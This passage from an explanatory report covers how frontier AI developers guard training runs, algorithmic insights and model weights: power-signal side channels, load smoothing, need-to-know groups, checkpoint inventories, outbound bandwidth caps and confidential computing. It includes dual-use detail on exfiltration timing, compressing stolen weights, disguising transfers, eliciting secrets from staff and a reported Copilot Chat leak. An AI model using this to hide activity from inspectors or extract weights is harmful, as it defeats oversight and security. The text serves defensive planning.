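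Some fast signals could leave through the air instead. The usual protection is *shielding*, surrounding equipment with metal that absorbs or reflects the field. How well a sheet of metal works depends on the frequency. A field falls to about 37% of its strength within one *skin depth* of the metal. In copper, the skin depth is about 0.07 millimeters at 1 megahertz, 0.5 millimeters at 20 kilohertz, and 8.5 millimeters at the 60 Hz of the American grid. A thin copper lining can block radio signals but does little against the magnetic field of a power cable. In the H200 experiment, most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, where shielding requires thicker metal or heavier magnetic alloys.

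Shielding a whole training hall would be difficult, because every door, air duct, water pipe and cable creates a gap that needs its own treatment. Shielding also doesn't hide the pattern of power use, which leaves the hall on the supply cables. A developer gets more for its money by shielding a small room where staff handle encryption keys and keeping strangers far enough from the training hall. Distance costs little if the developer already owns the land, but a tenant in a shared building may have only a wall between its servers and somebody else's.

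### Protecting the readings and the equipment

The cheapest protection is to restrict who can see the readings. A developer can ask the utility to treat the billing data and the fast data as confidential, limit access to the engineers who need them, and log who opens them. Chatterjee and colleagues describe three ways to use waveform recorders: streaming everything to the cloud, recording in the substation only when an event triggers it, or analyzing the data in the substation and sending only a summary. They discuss these options because the full data are large, but sending only a summary also leaves less for an intruder to steal from the central system.

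Deleting old readings would protect the developer further, but it could make the grid less safe. The engineers in Virginia recognized the swings as normal because they had a year of history to compare them with. A better compromise is to keep the detailed archive in a separate system with few users, while still giving regulators and grid operators whatever they need from it.

Mishra and colleagues replaced the names of the substations with letters, but they gave the data center's rated power, the month it first drew electricity, and the size and number of generating units of the nearest power plant. Although each detail helps other engineers understand the case, together they might allow a patient analyst to identify the site. The developer could ask to check such a paper before publication, and the authors could give ranges instead of exact figures.

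The developer's own systems hold similar data. Choukse and colleagues recommend constant, fast monitoring of a data center's power so that the operator can react before an oscillation causes damage. The monitoring creates another detailed record of the run, often on building management systems that the people protecting the model weights don't manage.

Equipment that carries power also needs physical protection. A coil like the one in the H200 experiment can go around a cable without interrupting the power, so installing one needn't trigger an alarm. Guards and cameras should cover the substation and switch rooms as well as the server halls, and staff should know which meters and sensors belong there. On a rented site, the landlord or the utility controls much of this equipment, so the tenant has to write inspections into its contract. The developer can't guard every kilometer of transmission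 line, but a sensor farther from the site picks up a weaker signal, mixed with the load of other customers.

### Smoothing the load for the grid

Operators of large training sites already reduce the regular swings in their power use, to protect the power grid rather than for secrecy. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can build up a much larger oscillation. According to Choukse and colleagues, these frequencies are below 1 Hz for long transmission lines, between about 1 and 2.5 Hz for neighboring power plants, and above 7 Hz for turbine shafts. Long exposure to such oscillation can damage a shaft. Power plants also can't follow rapid changes in load. Nvidia says they may take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Utilities therefore limit how fast a site's load may change and how strongly it may oscillate.

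Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet these limits. The first uses software to give the chips extra calculations whenever their power use falls. Their version slowed training by less than 5%, which could add almost five days to a 90-day run. It also occupied many ordinary processors, and a fault in the extra calculations could crash the training. The energy is wasted unless the extra calculations are useful.

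The second is a *power floor* built into the chip. Nvidia's GB200 can keep its power from falling below a set level, up to 90% of its normal maximum. In a simulation based on the recorded training job, a 90% floor increased energy use by 10.5%. If the 100 MW site in the example stayed at 90 MW while its chips exchanged results, its average load would rise from 91 to 97 MW. Over 90 days that is about 13,000 megawatt-hours, or $900,000 at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. The feature also wears out with use. Chips briefly exceed their normal maximum by 10%, so even with a 90% floor their power can vary by at least 20%, and a 100 MW run could not meet the strictest limits, such as a maximum variation of 10 MW.

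The third is *energy storage* in the server racks, which charges while the chips exchange results and discharges while they compute. It wastes little energy and can lower the site's peak demand, but the equipment is expensive and takes up space. Enough storage to cover the start and end of a run would cost the most and seldom be used. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the regular power swings during training and the chips' own controls for starts, stops and emergencies.

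Smaller power fluctuations are also harder for a spy to interpret, but that is a poor reason to invest in smoothing. The billing meter still records when the load rose and by how much, and a power floor raises the average load. The utility also knows what the smoothing equipment is for, so an insider there would not mistake a steady load for an idle site.

Smoothing a developer's power draw changes what a meter records, whether the purpose is to protect the grid or to conceal a training run. A developer that wants to protect the grid can agree on limits with the utility, document the smoothing equipment, and let inspectors measure power between that equipment and the chips, where the run's power fluctuations are still present. If the developer chose the equipment's settings to stop an inspector from recognizing a run, it would be evading oversight.

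Equipment for smoothing power demand can itself suggest that a developer plans to train models at a site, because a site that only answers customers' requests needs less of it. Analysts might notice an order for in-rack energy storage, or a row of large batteries in a satellite image. These signs will become less useful if utilities start to require smoothing at every large AI site.

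## What staff and publications reveal

The people who build an AI model know things about it that no meter or camera can record. Their most valuable knowledge is algorithmic insights, such as a more efficient way to train a model. An insight leaves far less trace than a data center. It may fit into a few sentences, and an engineer who remembers it can take it to a new employer without copying a file.

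RAND has extended its five security levels from model weights to algorithmic insights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such insights, 38 of which came from RAND's earlier list for weights. The six additions include drawing information out of staff in casual conversation, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

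### Why insights are hard to contain

How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A custom training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. But the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is so simple that it could leak in one overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

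The same insight also tends to exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so securing the code doesn't stop one of them from explaining the recipe to an outsider. RAND's second security level for weights requires a developer to store them only on servers, never on laptops, but a developer can't confine what its researchers remember in this way.

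To estimate what insights are worth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. If a training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents with this year's methods, a rival using last year's methods would need about 280,000 to get the same result in the same time.

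The same rate provides a check on Aschenbrenner's extrapolation that American secrets could come to be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power. A factor of ten corresponds to a lead in methods of about 2.2 years, and a factor of a hundred to about 4.4 years. In 2025, experts put American developers seven to ten months ahead, which would be worth only about a factor of two even if the lead came entirely from better methods. But the trend is an average over many improvements, so it doesn't measure what a thief would gain from a particular one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't put a value on individual thefts.

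A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, whereas someone who steals weights can run the model immediately. But a well-equipped laboratory can apply the recipe to every model it trains afterwards.

### How insights leave the building

The experts worried most about human intelligence, which means spying through people instead of computers. They thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit some weaknesses, including employees who fall for a pretext and former employees who talk.

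In *elicitation*, a spy asks innocent-sounding questions without saying why she wants to know. AI researchers are easy targets because they like to discuss their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. At a conference poster session, a spy can ask which approaches failed, and the answer may save her own side months of experiments.

A visitor to an office can learn sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. In 2016, hired hackers tried this at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of their attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A spy can't copy a model's weights this way, because the file is far too large, but she could memorize a diagram or a few lines of code.

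A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may also reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the files it came from. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private projects.

### What analysts can learn from staff

Even if nobody reveals an insight, the staff's public activities can show what a developer is working on.

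Job advertisements reveal the technical problems a developer is working on, as well as its locations. According to CFR's *DeepSeek*, one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's two main improvements was programming its hardware at a low level to make up for the limited rate at which its chips could exchange data. An advertisement for that skill would have shown a rival which bottleneck the company was trying to remove. A developer can advertise for a broader skill, though it will then get more unsuitable applicants.

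Papers and talks reveal more than their results. A paper's author list shows who works together, and its experiments show roughly how much computation the group had. A speaker can't control what she is asked after a talk, so she should decide beforehand which questions to decline. If she declines only the question about data, the audience learns that the data matter.

Social media posts are hard to control because employees write them in their own time. A photograph of a team dinner may show a whiteboard or who is on the team. If twenty engineers who normally post every day stop posting in the same week, an analyst may suspect that a training run has started.

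Travel exposes researchers' devices as well as their plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that border officials often search devices under the pretext of security inspections, and that capable spies can get at laptops left in hotel rooms. Researchers who take an empty laptop to a conference don't expose any secrets if they lose it.

Staff departures are visible because people update their public profiles. If three specialists in the same subject leave for one rival, other companies can guess what the rival plans to build. The former employer can cut off their access and remind them of their confidentiality agreements, but it can't take back what they remember. Copying files at least leaves a record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a criminal case in which prosecutors accused an engineer of uploading his employer's technical files and then leaving to start his own company.

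### Flyorov's letter

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium can split without being hit by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Flyorov found no response and no other new papers on fission. The leading Western fission physicists had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that their governments had made the work secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build a bomb.

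The letter's influence is uncertain, since Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on an atomic bomb in 1941. But Flyorov reached the right conclusion without secret sources, because he knew the field well enough to notice who had stopped publishing.

His discovery illustrates what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call contrast. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a research group has found something important. She estimates that a group with such a finding would stop publishing for six months 50% of the time, and that a group without one would do so 5% of the time. If the group does stop for six months, the likelihood ratio is 10, and her estimate rises to 53%.

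An analyst would learn much less from a laboratory that had always held back every paper on the subject for six months. The delay would be equally likely with or without a discovery, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. Sudden changes therefore reveal more than steady policies, and a developer should introduce its rules before it has anything to hide. If it introduces them after a discovery, applying them to every group at once will still cause a gap in publications, but the gap won't show which group made the discovery. That group also needs something harmless to publish when the six months are over.

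### The DeepSeek surprise

Outsiders can also miss progress that is poorly hidden. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which the company said compared well with leading Western models and cost far less to develop. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025). A week later, as American stocks lost more than $1 trillion, President Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries", Fortune (2025) reported.

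These reactions show alarm, but they don't show what the government had known. The best public evidence on that is an opinion column, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, which reports that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The column also notes that much of what the intelligence agencies knew is classified, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. Lower-level staff may have already written a warning that the senior officials missed.

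AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses the episode to argue that chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, and that governments should also watch for new algorithms, network designs and ways to learn from less data. The article relies on The Cipher Brief for the officials' surprise, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its main point is still sound, because a satellite can't show that a laboratory has learned to do more with the same chips.

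Better sources on DeepSeek existed. Chinese media had profiled the company in 2023, covering its ambition to build human-level AI and its new office of 1,950 square meters. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. An analyst could also have inferred from DeepSeek's lack of chips that it might look for ways to work around the shortage. Mike Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told The Washington Times (2025) that American export controls naturally push Chinese engineers toward different methods. These signs are easier to see in hindsight, as The Cipher Brief admits, and DeepSeek was one of many Chinese AI companies in 2023.

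Published figures can still be misunderstood. In its technical report on V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts later estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Anyone who compared the $5.6 million with an American laboratory's whole budget would have greatly overestimated the savings.

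The episode suggests that conversations, drafts and staff departures deserve more attention than overhead imagery from a developer that wants to protect a better method. DeepSeek itself chose to publish much of its method.

### Need-to-know groups

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider *compartmentalization* the most important protection for insights. A developer divides its secrets among groups and lets people see only what they need for their work, so that one thief or careless employee can't reveal everything. Each level includes the measures of those below it and adds stricter rules.

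| Level | Who can see an insight | Devices and travel | Workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee who can log in | Security software on important computers | No special rules |
| 2 | Teams that need it, as their managers judge | Company control of phones and laptops that can reach insights | No special rules |
| 3 | Named people in documented groups with code names | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research | Clear desks, and no view in through the windows |
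| 4 | The same, with separate encryption keys for each group and two people needed to open the most sensitive insights | Prior approval for foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places | Soundproof and shielded rooms, no personal phones |
| 5 | People with a security clearance or similar vetting, who belong to only one of the most sensitive groups | No remote work, and for some staff no travel to risky places | Rooms built to US standards for secret intelligence, perhaps with living quarters on site |

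Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computation. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. Without rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team's leader sends her a summary that answers her question. At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the security staff get an alert that the two groups have never exchanged material before. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people watch as her answer is delivered on a storage device.

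The level 2 summary gives Dr. Chen what she needs with almost no downside, so it is a good place to start. Higher levels protect against stronger adversaries, but each question takes longer to answer, and she may stop asking.

OpenAI has adopted something close to level 3, with some measures from level 4. Employees may discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it, a practice the company calls "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which draws on the Financial Times. The company used it for o1, code-named "Strawberry". OpenAI has also introduced biometric access controls and keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection. It vets staff more strictly too, and reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).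 In a statement on security, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems, intellectual property and models.

### Publication, travel and secure rooms

In a *publication review*, someone who knows the developer's list of critical information reads papers, blog posts and talks before they go out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce this only at level 4, which is meant to defend against state-sponsored attackers. That seems late, since anyone can read a paper, including the amateurs that level 1 is meant to stop. A short review takes little time, and a developer could start it at level 2 along with the security training that RAND recommends there.

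The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. Such a delay suits methods that rivals would soon discover anyway. Delaying every paper on the subject would work better, because delaying only the strategic ones can show outsiders which papers the company valued.

DeepSeek has combined open publication with strict control of its staff. In March 2025 The Information reported that the company had barred some employees from traveling abroad freely and that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, held their passports. A travel ban makes elicitation at foreign conferences impossible, but it can also reveal who matters, because a well-known researcher who suddenly stops attending conferences probably works on something sensitive. Approving trips case by case and sending people with empty devices is less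 conspicuous and respects their freedom.

Secure rooms protect the most detailed conversations. They exclude phones and block sound, because a directional microphone can pick up speech from 150 meters away. RAND's experts disagreed about soundproofing and shielding. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted they were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A developer that isn't sure could start with one windowless inner room, which provides some of the benefit without rebuilding the office.

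### What secrecy costs a laboratory

The most immediate drawback is slower research. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting has frustrated some of OpenAI's teams and slowed their collaboration. Groups that can't see each other's work may also repeat the same failed experiment. RAND's measures for level 4 include planting slightly altered versions of a recipe so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker, but an honest colleague might then train a model with the wrong settings.

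As with model weights, RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the drawbacks. Their views here deserve some caution, because only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise. The others knew a great deal about theft but less about what makes a research group productive.

Strict rules also make hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations on papers, so a laboratory that forbids publishing has to offer something else, such as more money or computing power. At level 5, RAND would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Few people of any nationality would want to live next to the laboratory. Researchers who leave because of the rules take their knowledge with them, so an overly strict policy can itself cause leaks.

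When a developer publishes less, outsiders lose a way to check its work. A reviewer might block a paper because it reveals a valuable method or because it shows that the company's model is unsafe, and outsiders can't tell which. The company could require reviewers to release a paper unless they can name an item on the critical information list that it would expose. Secrecy can also hide security failures. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, OpenAI told its employees but not the public about the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum, and some employees worried that a foreign government could get in the same way.

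Outside evaluators can still examine a secret project in depth. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors work either in secure rooms, where they have full access to a model but can't take out paper or storage devices, or on locked-down laptops that have only a screen and a keyboard. Their reason is that auditors who can only send questions to a model from outside may miss serious faults. They leave open whether such a room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. These restrictions protect weights better than insights, because an auditor can remember a method after leaving. The developer therefore has to rely partly on a confidentiality agreement, which shouldn't restrict what the auditor tells regulators.

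Employees who want to report a danger need protection from the developer's own security measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a way to report concerns without fear of reprisal as early as level 2, but they describe it as a channel for security problems, such as abuses by insiders. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous also needs a safe way to report it. At level 4, the developer also monitors building entries and the content of staff communications, and a manager could use these records to find out who has been talking to a regulator. The developer can exclude reports to regulators from this monitoring and state in every confidentiality agreement that such reports are allowed.

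An employee in a need-to-know group who sees only one part of a project may not recognize the danger in the whole. At least a few safety staff therefore need access to all the groups, even though level 5 forbids this for the most sensitive ones. These staff would be attractive targets for a spy, so the developer should vet them carefully and keep their number small.

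## Model weights: where copies are kept and what secrecy cannot protect

Unlike an algorithmic insight, a trained model is a file stored on particular machines, so its developer can list the copies of the weights and guard each one. The list can get long, because developers copy a large model many times between the first weeks of training and the last customer request.

The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two bytes. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

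### From checkpoint to inference server

During a training run, the software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's current state that lets the run resume after a fault. A checkpoint usually also contains data that the training method needs for its next step, so it can be several times as large as the weights alone.

Suppose the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections is training a model with a trillion parameters, and each checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB. If the developer saves a checkpoint every three hours and keeps one a day, a 90-day run leaves 90 checkpoints totaling 1,080 TB. The late checkpoints work almost as well as the finished model, so the one from day 88 is nearly as useful to a thief as the one from day 90.

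Saving 12 TB in two minutes requires 800 gigabits per second. Anyone monitoring the site's storage network would see a burst of this size every three hours and could tell when the run began and ended.

After training, the developer puts the finished weights in long-term storage and makes backups. Researchers load the model onto other servers to test or adapt it, and adapting it creates new versions. The developer then sends the chosen version to the data centers that will process customers' requests.

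The number of copies grows fastest at this last stage. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice perhaps 16. A developer that used 100,000 H100s to run this model would have about 6,250 copies in memory. Many servers also keep a copy on a local disk so they can restart quickly.

| Stage | Where the copies are | What someone can observe without reading the weights |
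|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoint storage at the training site | Regular bursts of data, file sizes, start and end of the run |
| Storage | Central stores and backups | Storage names, file sizes, who opened a file and when |
| Transfer | Network links or drives between sites | Volume, time, sender and receiver |
| Inference | Memory and disks of many servers | Reads of the whole file at each start, number of servers |

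Almost none of this is visible from the street or a satellite. To see it, an adversary would need a source at the cloud company or network operator, or access to the developer's logs.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It barely changes the file's size, and the network still needs a destination address to deliver it. An employee of the network operator can therefore see that 1 TB went from one data center to another on a certain night, though she can't read the parameters. If she believes the data are model weights, she can estimate that the model has about a trillion parameters if each takes one byte, or 500 billion if each takes two.

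One such transfer is weak evidence, because video archives and training data can be just as large. A transfer of 1 TB from the training site to each of eight inference sites within two days is much stronger evidence that a new model is about to go into service.

A developer can hide the exact size of the weights by *padding*, or adding meaningless data until every transfer is the same size. If it pads every transfer to 4 TB, a transfer at 1 gigabit per second takes about nine hours instead of two. The observer can no longer estimate the number of parameters, but she still knows when the transfer took place and where the data went.

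### Counting the copies

A developer can't protect a copy of its weights that it has forgotten. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way weights could be stolen. These include backups, checkpoints left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher never deleted. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. Attackers got Uber user records from backups in a less protected part of the company's systems. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data because an access token gave access to more files than intended.

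An inventory should state where each copy is, what it is for, who is responsible for it, and when to delete it. The developer should then search its storage regularly for unlisted copies. RAND's second security level still lets researchers make their own copies if the company keeps track of them. The third level allows only a small number of centrally managed stores. Anyone who wants another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and no more than 20 people can make copies.

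Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer can avoid part of this dispute by letting most researchers use the model through an interface that never gives them the weights. However, RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally requires full access to the weights.

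The hypothetical developer could delete most of its 90 checkpoints when the run ends, which would save storage and reduce the risk of theft. However, researchers who study how abilities emerge during training would have fewer checkpoints to examine, and the developer should keep any that a regulator or outside evaluator may need.

For the remaining copies, an *access log* records who opened the file and when. An intruder who controls a server may try to delete these records, so RAND wants logs that accept new entries but no changes, and at level 4 a one-way hardware connection that sends the logs to a separate network. Access to the log should also be restricted, since a spy could use it to learn which employees have access to the weights and how many servers are running a new model.

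### Limiting outgoing bandwidth

A thief who has broken into a server still has to get the file out. The time this takes is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 93 days at 1 megabit per second, and 51 years at 5 kilobits per second.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
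|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days |
| 12.7 kbit/s (5% of a 1 TB file per year) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 5 kbit/s | 51 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 kbit/s (400 KB per hour) | 285 years | 29 years |

RAND suggests two of these rates. At level 3, researchers can run any code they like on a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At level 4, hardware limits the total data leaving the protected site, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise the limit.

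The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. A model often works reasonably well with only 4 bits per parameter, and even part of a model may be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file. A factor of ten may be too low. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting transfer time from months to days, though their main tests used small models. Compressed to a hundredth of its size, a 1 TB model would take 73 days to pass through the 5% limit.

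People with permission to take data out also need a limit. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take out 1 TB. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. The quota therefore protects a 1 TB model well against one insider, but not against someone who has taken over the account system.

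RAND describes a heated debate among its experts about output limits in general. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would cause little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

Part of the disagreement may be about which systems to limit. A *token*, the word fragment that language models produce, takes up about four bytes, so the 5% limit lets through about 400 tokens a second. That is enough for eight users at a time if each receives 50 tokens a second. A research server or a backup store can operate under such a limit, but a popular chat service can't. A service with 100,000 users at a time would send out 20 MB of text a second, or 1 TB every 14 hours.

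*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the same trade-off. The defender benefits because weights are large and a model's work and output are predictable, but the attacker benefits because customers expect to make an enormous number of requests. On a busy service, the volume of outgoing data alone would not reveal a theft, so the developer has to check whether the data are the model's answers. The paper studies such checks but leaves out other theft routes, such as an employee's laptop or a stolen machine.

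A strict limit also stops the developer from moving its own model. If only 5% of the weights can leave each year, sending them all to a new inference site would take 20 years. The developer needs a separate route that it opens only after several people have approved the transfer and closes afterwards. A thief would be most interested in that route, so the date of the transfer belongs on the list of critical information.

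### Neutral names and routine transfers

The name of a storage area spreads further than the files in it, because it appears in logs, invoices, error messages and requests for technical support. A cloud technician who sees a storage area named after an unreleased model learns that the model exists and where it is. A name such as "archive-4471" reveals neither. Choosing such a name before training starts takes no extra work, but if the developer renames the storage later, both names may remain in the logs.

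Giving a weights file a neutral name won't hide it from an intruder who can sort files by size or see which ones thousands of servers read. An employee who doesn't know what the file is may also delete it or copy it somewhere unsafe. The security team needs a register that matches names to contents, and auditors and regulators should be able to see it, so that the contents are hidden only from people without a right to know.

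RAND also suggests putting a fake copy of the weights, in a file labeled "weights", on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, and treating any attempt to open it as an alarm. Many of the experts thought such traps were ineffective. A careful thief might also distrust a file with that label if the company gives every other file a dull name.

A developer can make the transfer of a new model look routine by sending the same volume of encrypted data between its sites every night. On most nights the data are ordinary backups, and on one night they include the model. An observer at the network operator sees no change that night. Sending 2 TB in eight hours takes about 560 Mbit/s, which a private link between large data centers can easily carry. Like the engineers' year-round visits in the earlier example, the nightly traffic has to start long before the developer has a model to transfer.

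The transfers may also start to look routine to the developer's own security team. If 2 TB leaves the site every night and nobody checks what it contains, a thief can send stolen data out on the same schedule. The team should therefore know the contents and destination of each transfer beforehand, and investigate any that it didn't expect. It should also keep accurate records for inspectors, because the transfer pattern, which is designed to look ordinary to spies, won't show them what was sent.

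### Encrypting the weights during use

A server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for computing directly on encrypted data aren't mature enough for large models. An intruder who controls the operating system, or a technician at the cloud company, might therefore read the weights from memory, however well the developer encrypts the stored file.

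*Confidential computing* reduces this risk by running the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the hardware that even the server's operating system can't read. This environment also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.

In outline, the server receives the weights encrypted. As it starts, its hardware measures the software it is about to run and signs a statement of the result, called an *attestation*. A separate service that holds the decryption key checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. The service releases the key to the protected environment only if the measurements match. The environment then decrypts the weights and runs the model. Users receive the answers, but nobody outside the environment receives the weights or the key.

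The protection depends on the approved software, because the hardware will run any function it contains, including one that outputs weights. RAND therefore wants experts to audit the code beforehand, and wants the key to be generated inside the environment and never leave it. The developer also has to trust the company that makes the chip, because anyone who stole that company's signing key could forge an attestation.

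AI chips create a further difficulty because they are separate from the server's main processor. Some, such as the H100, can decrypt data themselves. In other designs, the main processor has its own protected environment and passes the data to the chip over an encrypted connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the AI chip as a single device and leave out the fast links between chips. This is a large omission for a 1 TB model, which needs at least 13 H100s exchanging data over such links.

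RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for production on AI chips. The versions available then also didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. The 2025 paper sets out design principles for inference only, so training and research remain exposed. It warns that insecure backups of the weights could defeat the whole effort.

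Confidential computing also does not hide the signals a server gives off. An observer can still measure the power it draws, the 1 TB it loads when it starts and the answers it sends out.

### What the highest level would add

At level 5, RAND would keep weights in one of two places. Training and most research would happen on a network with no connection to the outside world. Public services would use a new kind of sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model, and has no function for exporting them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

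Data could leave the isolated network only after several people had reviewed it, and no more than 50 GB in total could leave each month. That limit allows 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, compared with the 5% allowed at level 4. The protection comes from the reviewers, who would have to miss a theft month after month for it to succeed.

Isolation is hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that automatic tests find unintended contact about 300 times a year on secret government networks that are supposed to have no outside connection. This is one person's figure, but it suggests that a developer should keep testing its isolated network after disconnecting it. RAND recommends software inside the protected area that constantly tries to reach the internet and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

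Level 5 also calls for eight independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Secrecy about the site could also be useful, but it could hardly count as one of these layers, because a single contractor can end it by talking.

### Why weights are not like a missile submarine

Hiding a file's location protects it much less well than hiding protects a missile submarine, whose main defense is being hard to find. A developer that conceals which of its sites holds its model weights therefore gets much less protection from secrecy than a submarine does.

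If a developer has ten copies of its weights and a thief gets one, hiding the other nine no longer keeps the model secret. This differs from hiding submarines, because when an enemy locates one of ten at sea, the other nine are still hidden and the tenth can move away.

Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of a physical object. A thief who copies a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory won't reveal the loss. RAND reports that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups of the kind that states sponsor last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer might spend that time making plans based on a lead it no longer has.

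Even if the developer discovers the theft, it can't make the stolen weights useless, as it could a stolen password by changing it. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains about models whose developers publish the weights. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, so delaying a theft by a year is useful even if the thief eventually succeeds.

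Hiding the building that holds the weights gives little protection if the server is connected to the internet, because a thief can reach it from another continent without knowing where it is. Hiding the building helps more if the developer isolates the network, because the thief then needs a person or device at the site and has to find out where it is. Keeping the location secret therefore becomes more useful as the developer's network security improves.

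Backups are a harder choice because each extra copy protects against loss but can also be stolen. A developer needs several copies in case of fire, error or attack. AWS customers lost data they had kept only in Bahrain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in any year each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 2% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent.

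| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 10 | practically zero | 18% |

A second and third copy of the weights greatly reduce the risk of loss, but further copies add almost nothing except risk of theft. Copies also aren't independent. Two in the same region may be lost in the same war, as happened in the Gulf, and one administrator's password may give access to every copy. Three copies in different regions, under different administrators, are better than ten in one system.

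Encrypting the backups and keeping the key elsewhere makes each copy much less useful to a thief. The developer then has to protect the key against loss as well as theft. At level 5, RAND forbids any method of recovering a lost key, because a thief could use the same method, so losing the key would make the backup permanently unreadable.

The comparison with submarines does hold for attacks meant to destroy the model. The attacker has to find every copy, and a small encrypted backup in an unremarkable building is very hard to find. A developer worried about missiles therefore has good reason to keep the locations of its backups secret. This secrecy protects much less against theft, because a thief needs to find only one copy.

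### Are large files easier to guard than ideas?

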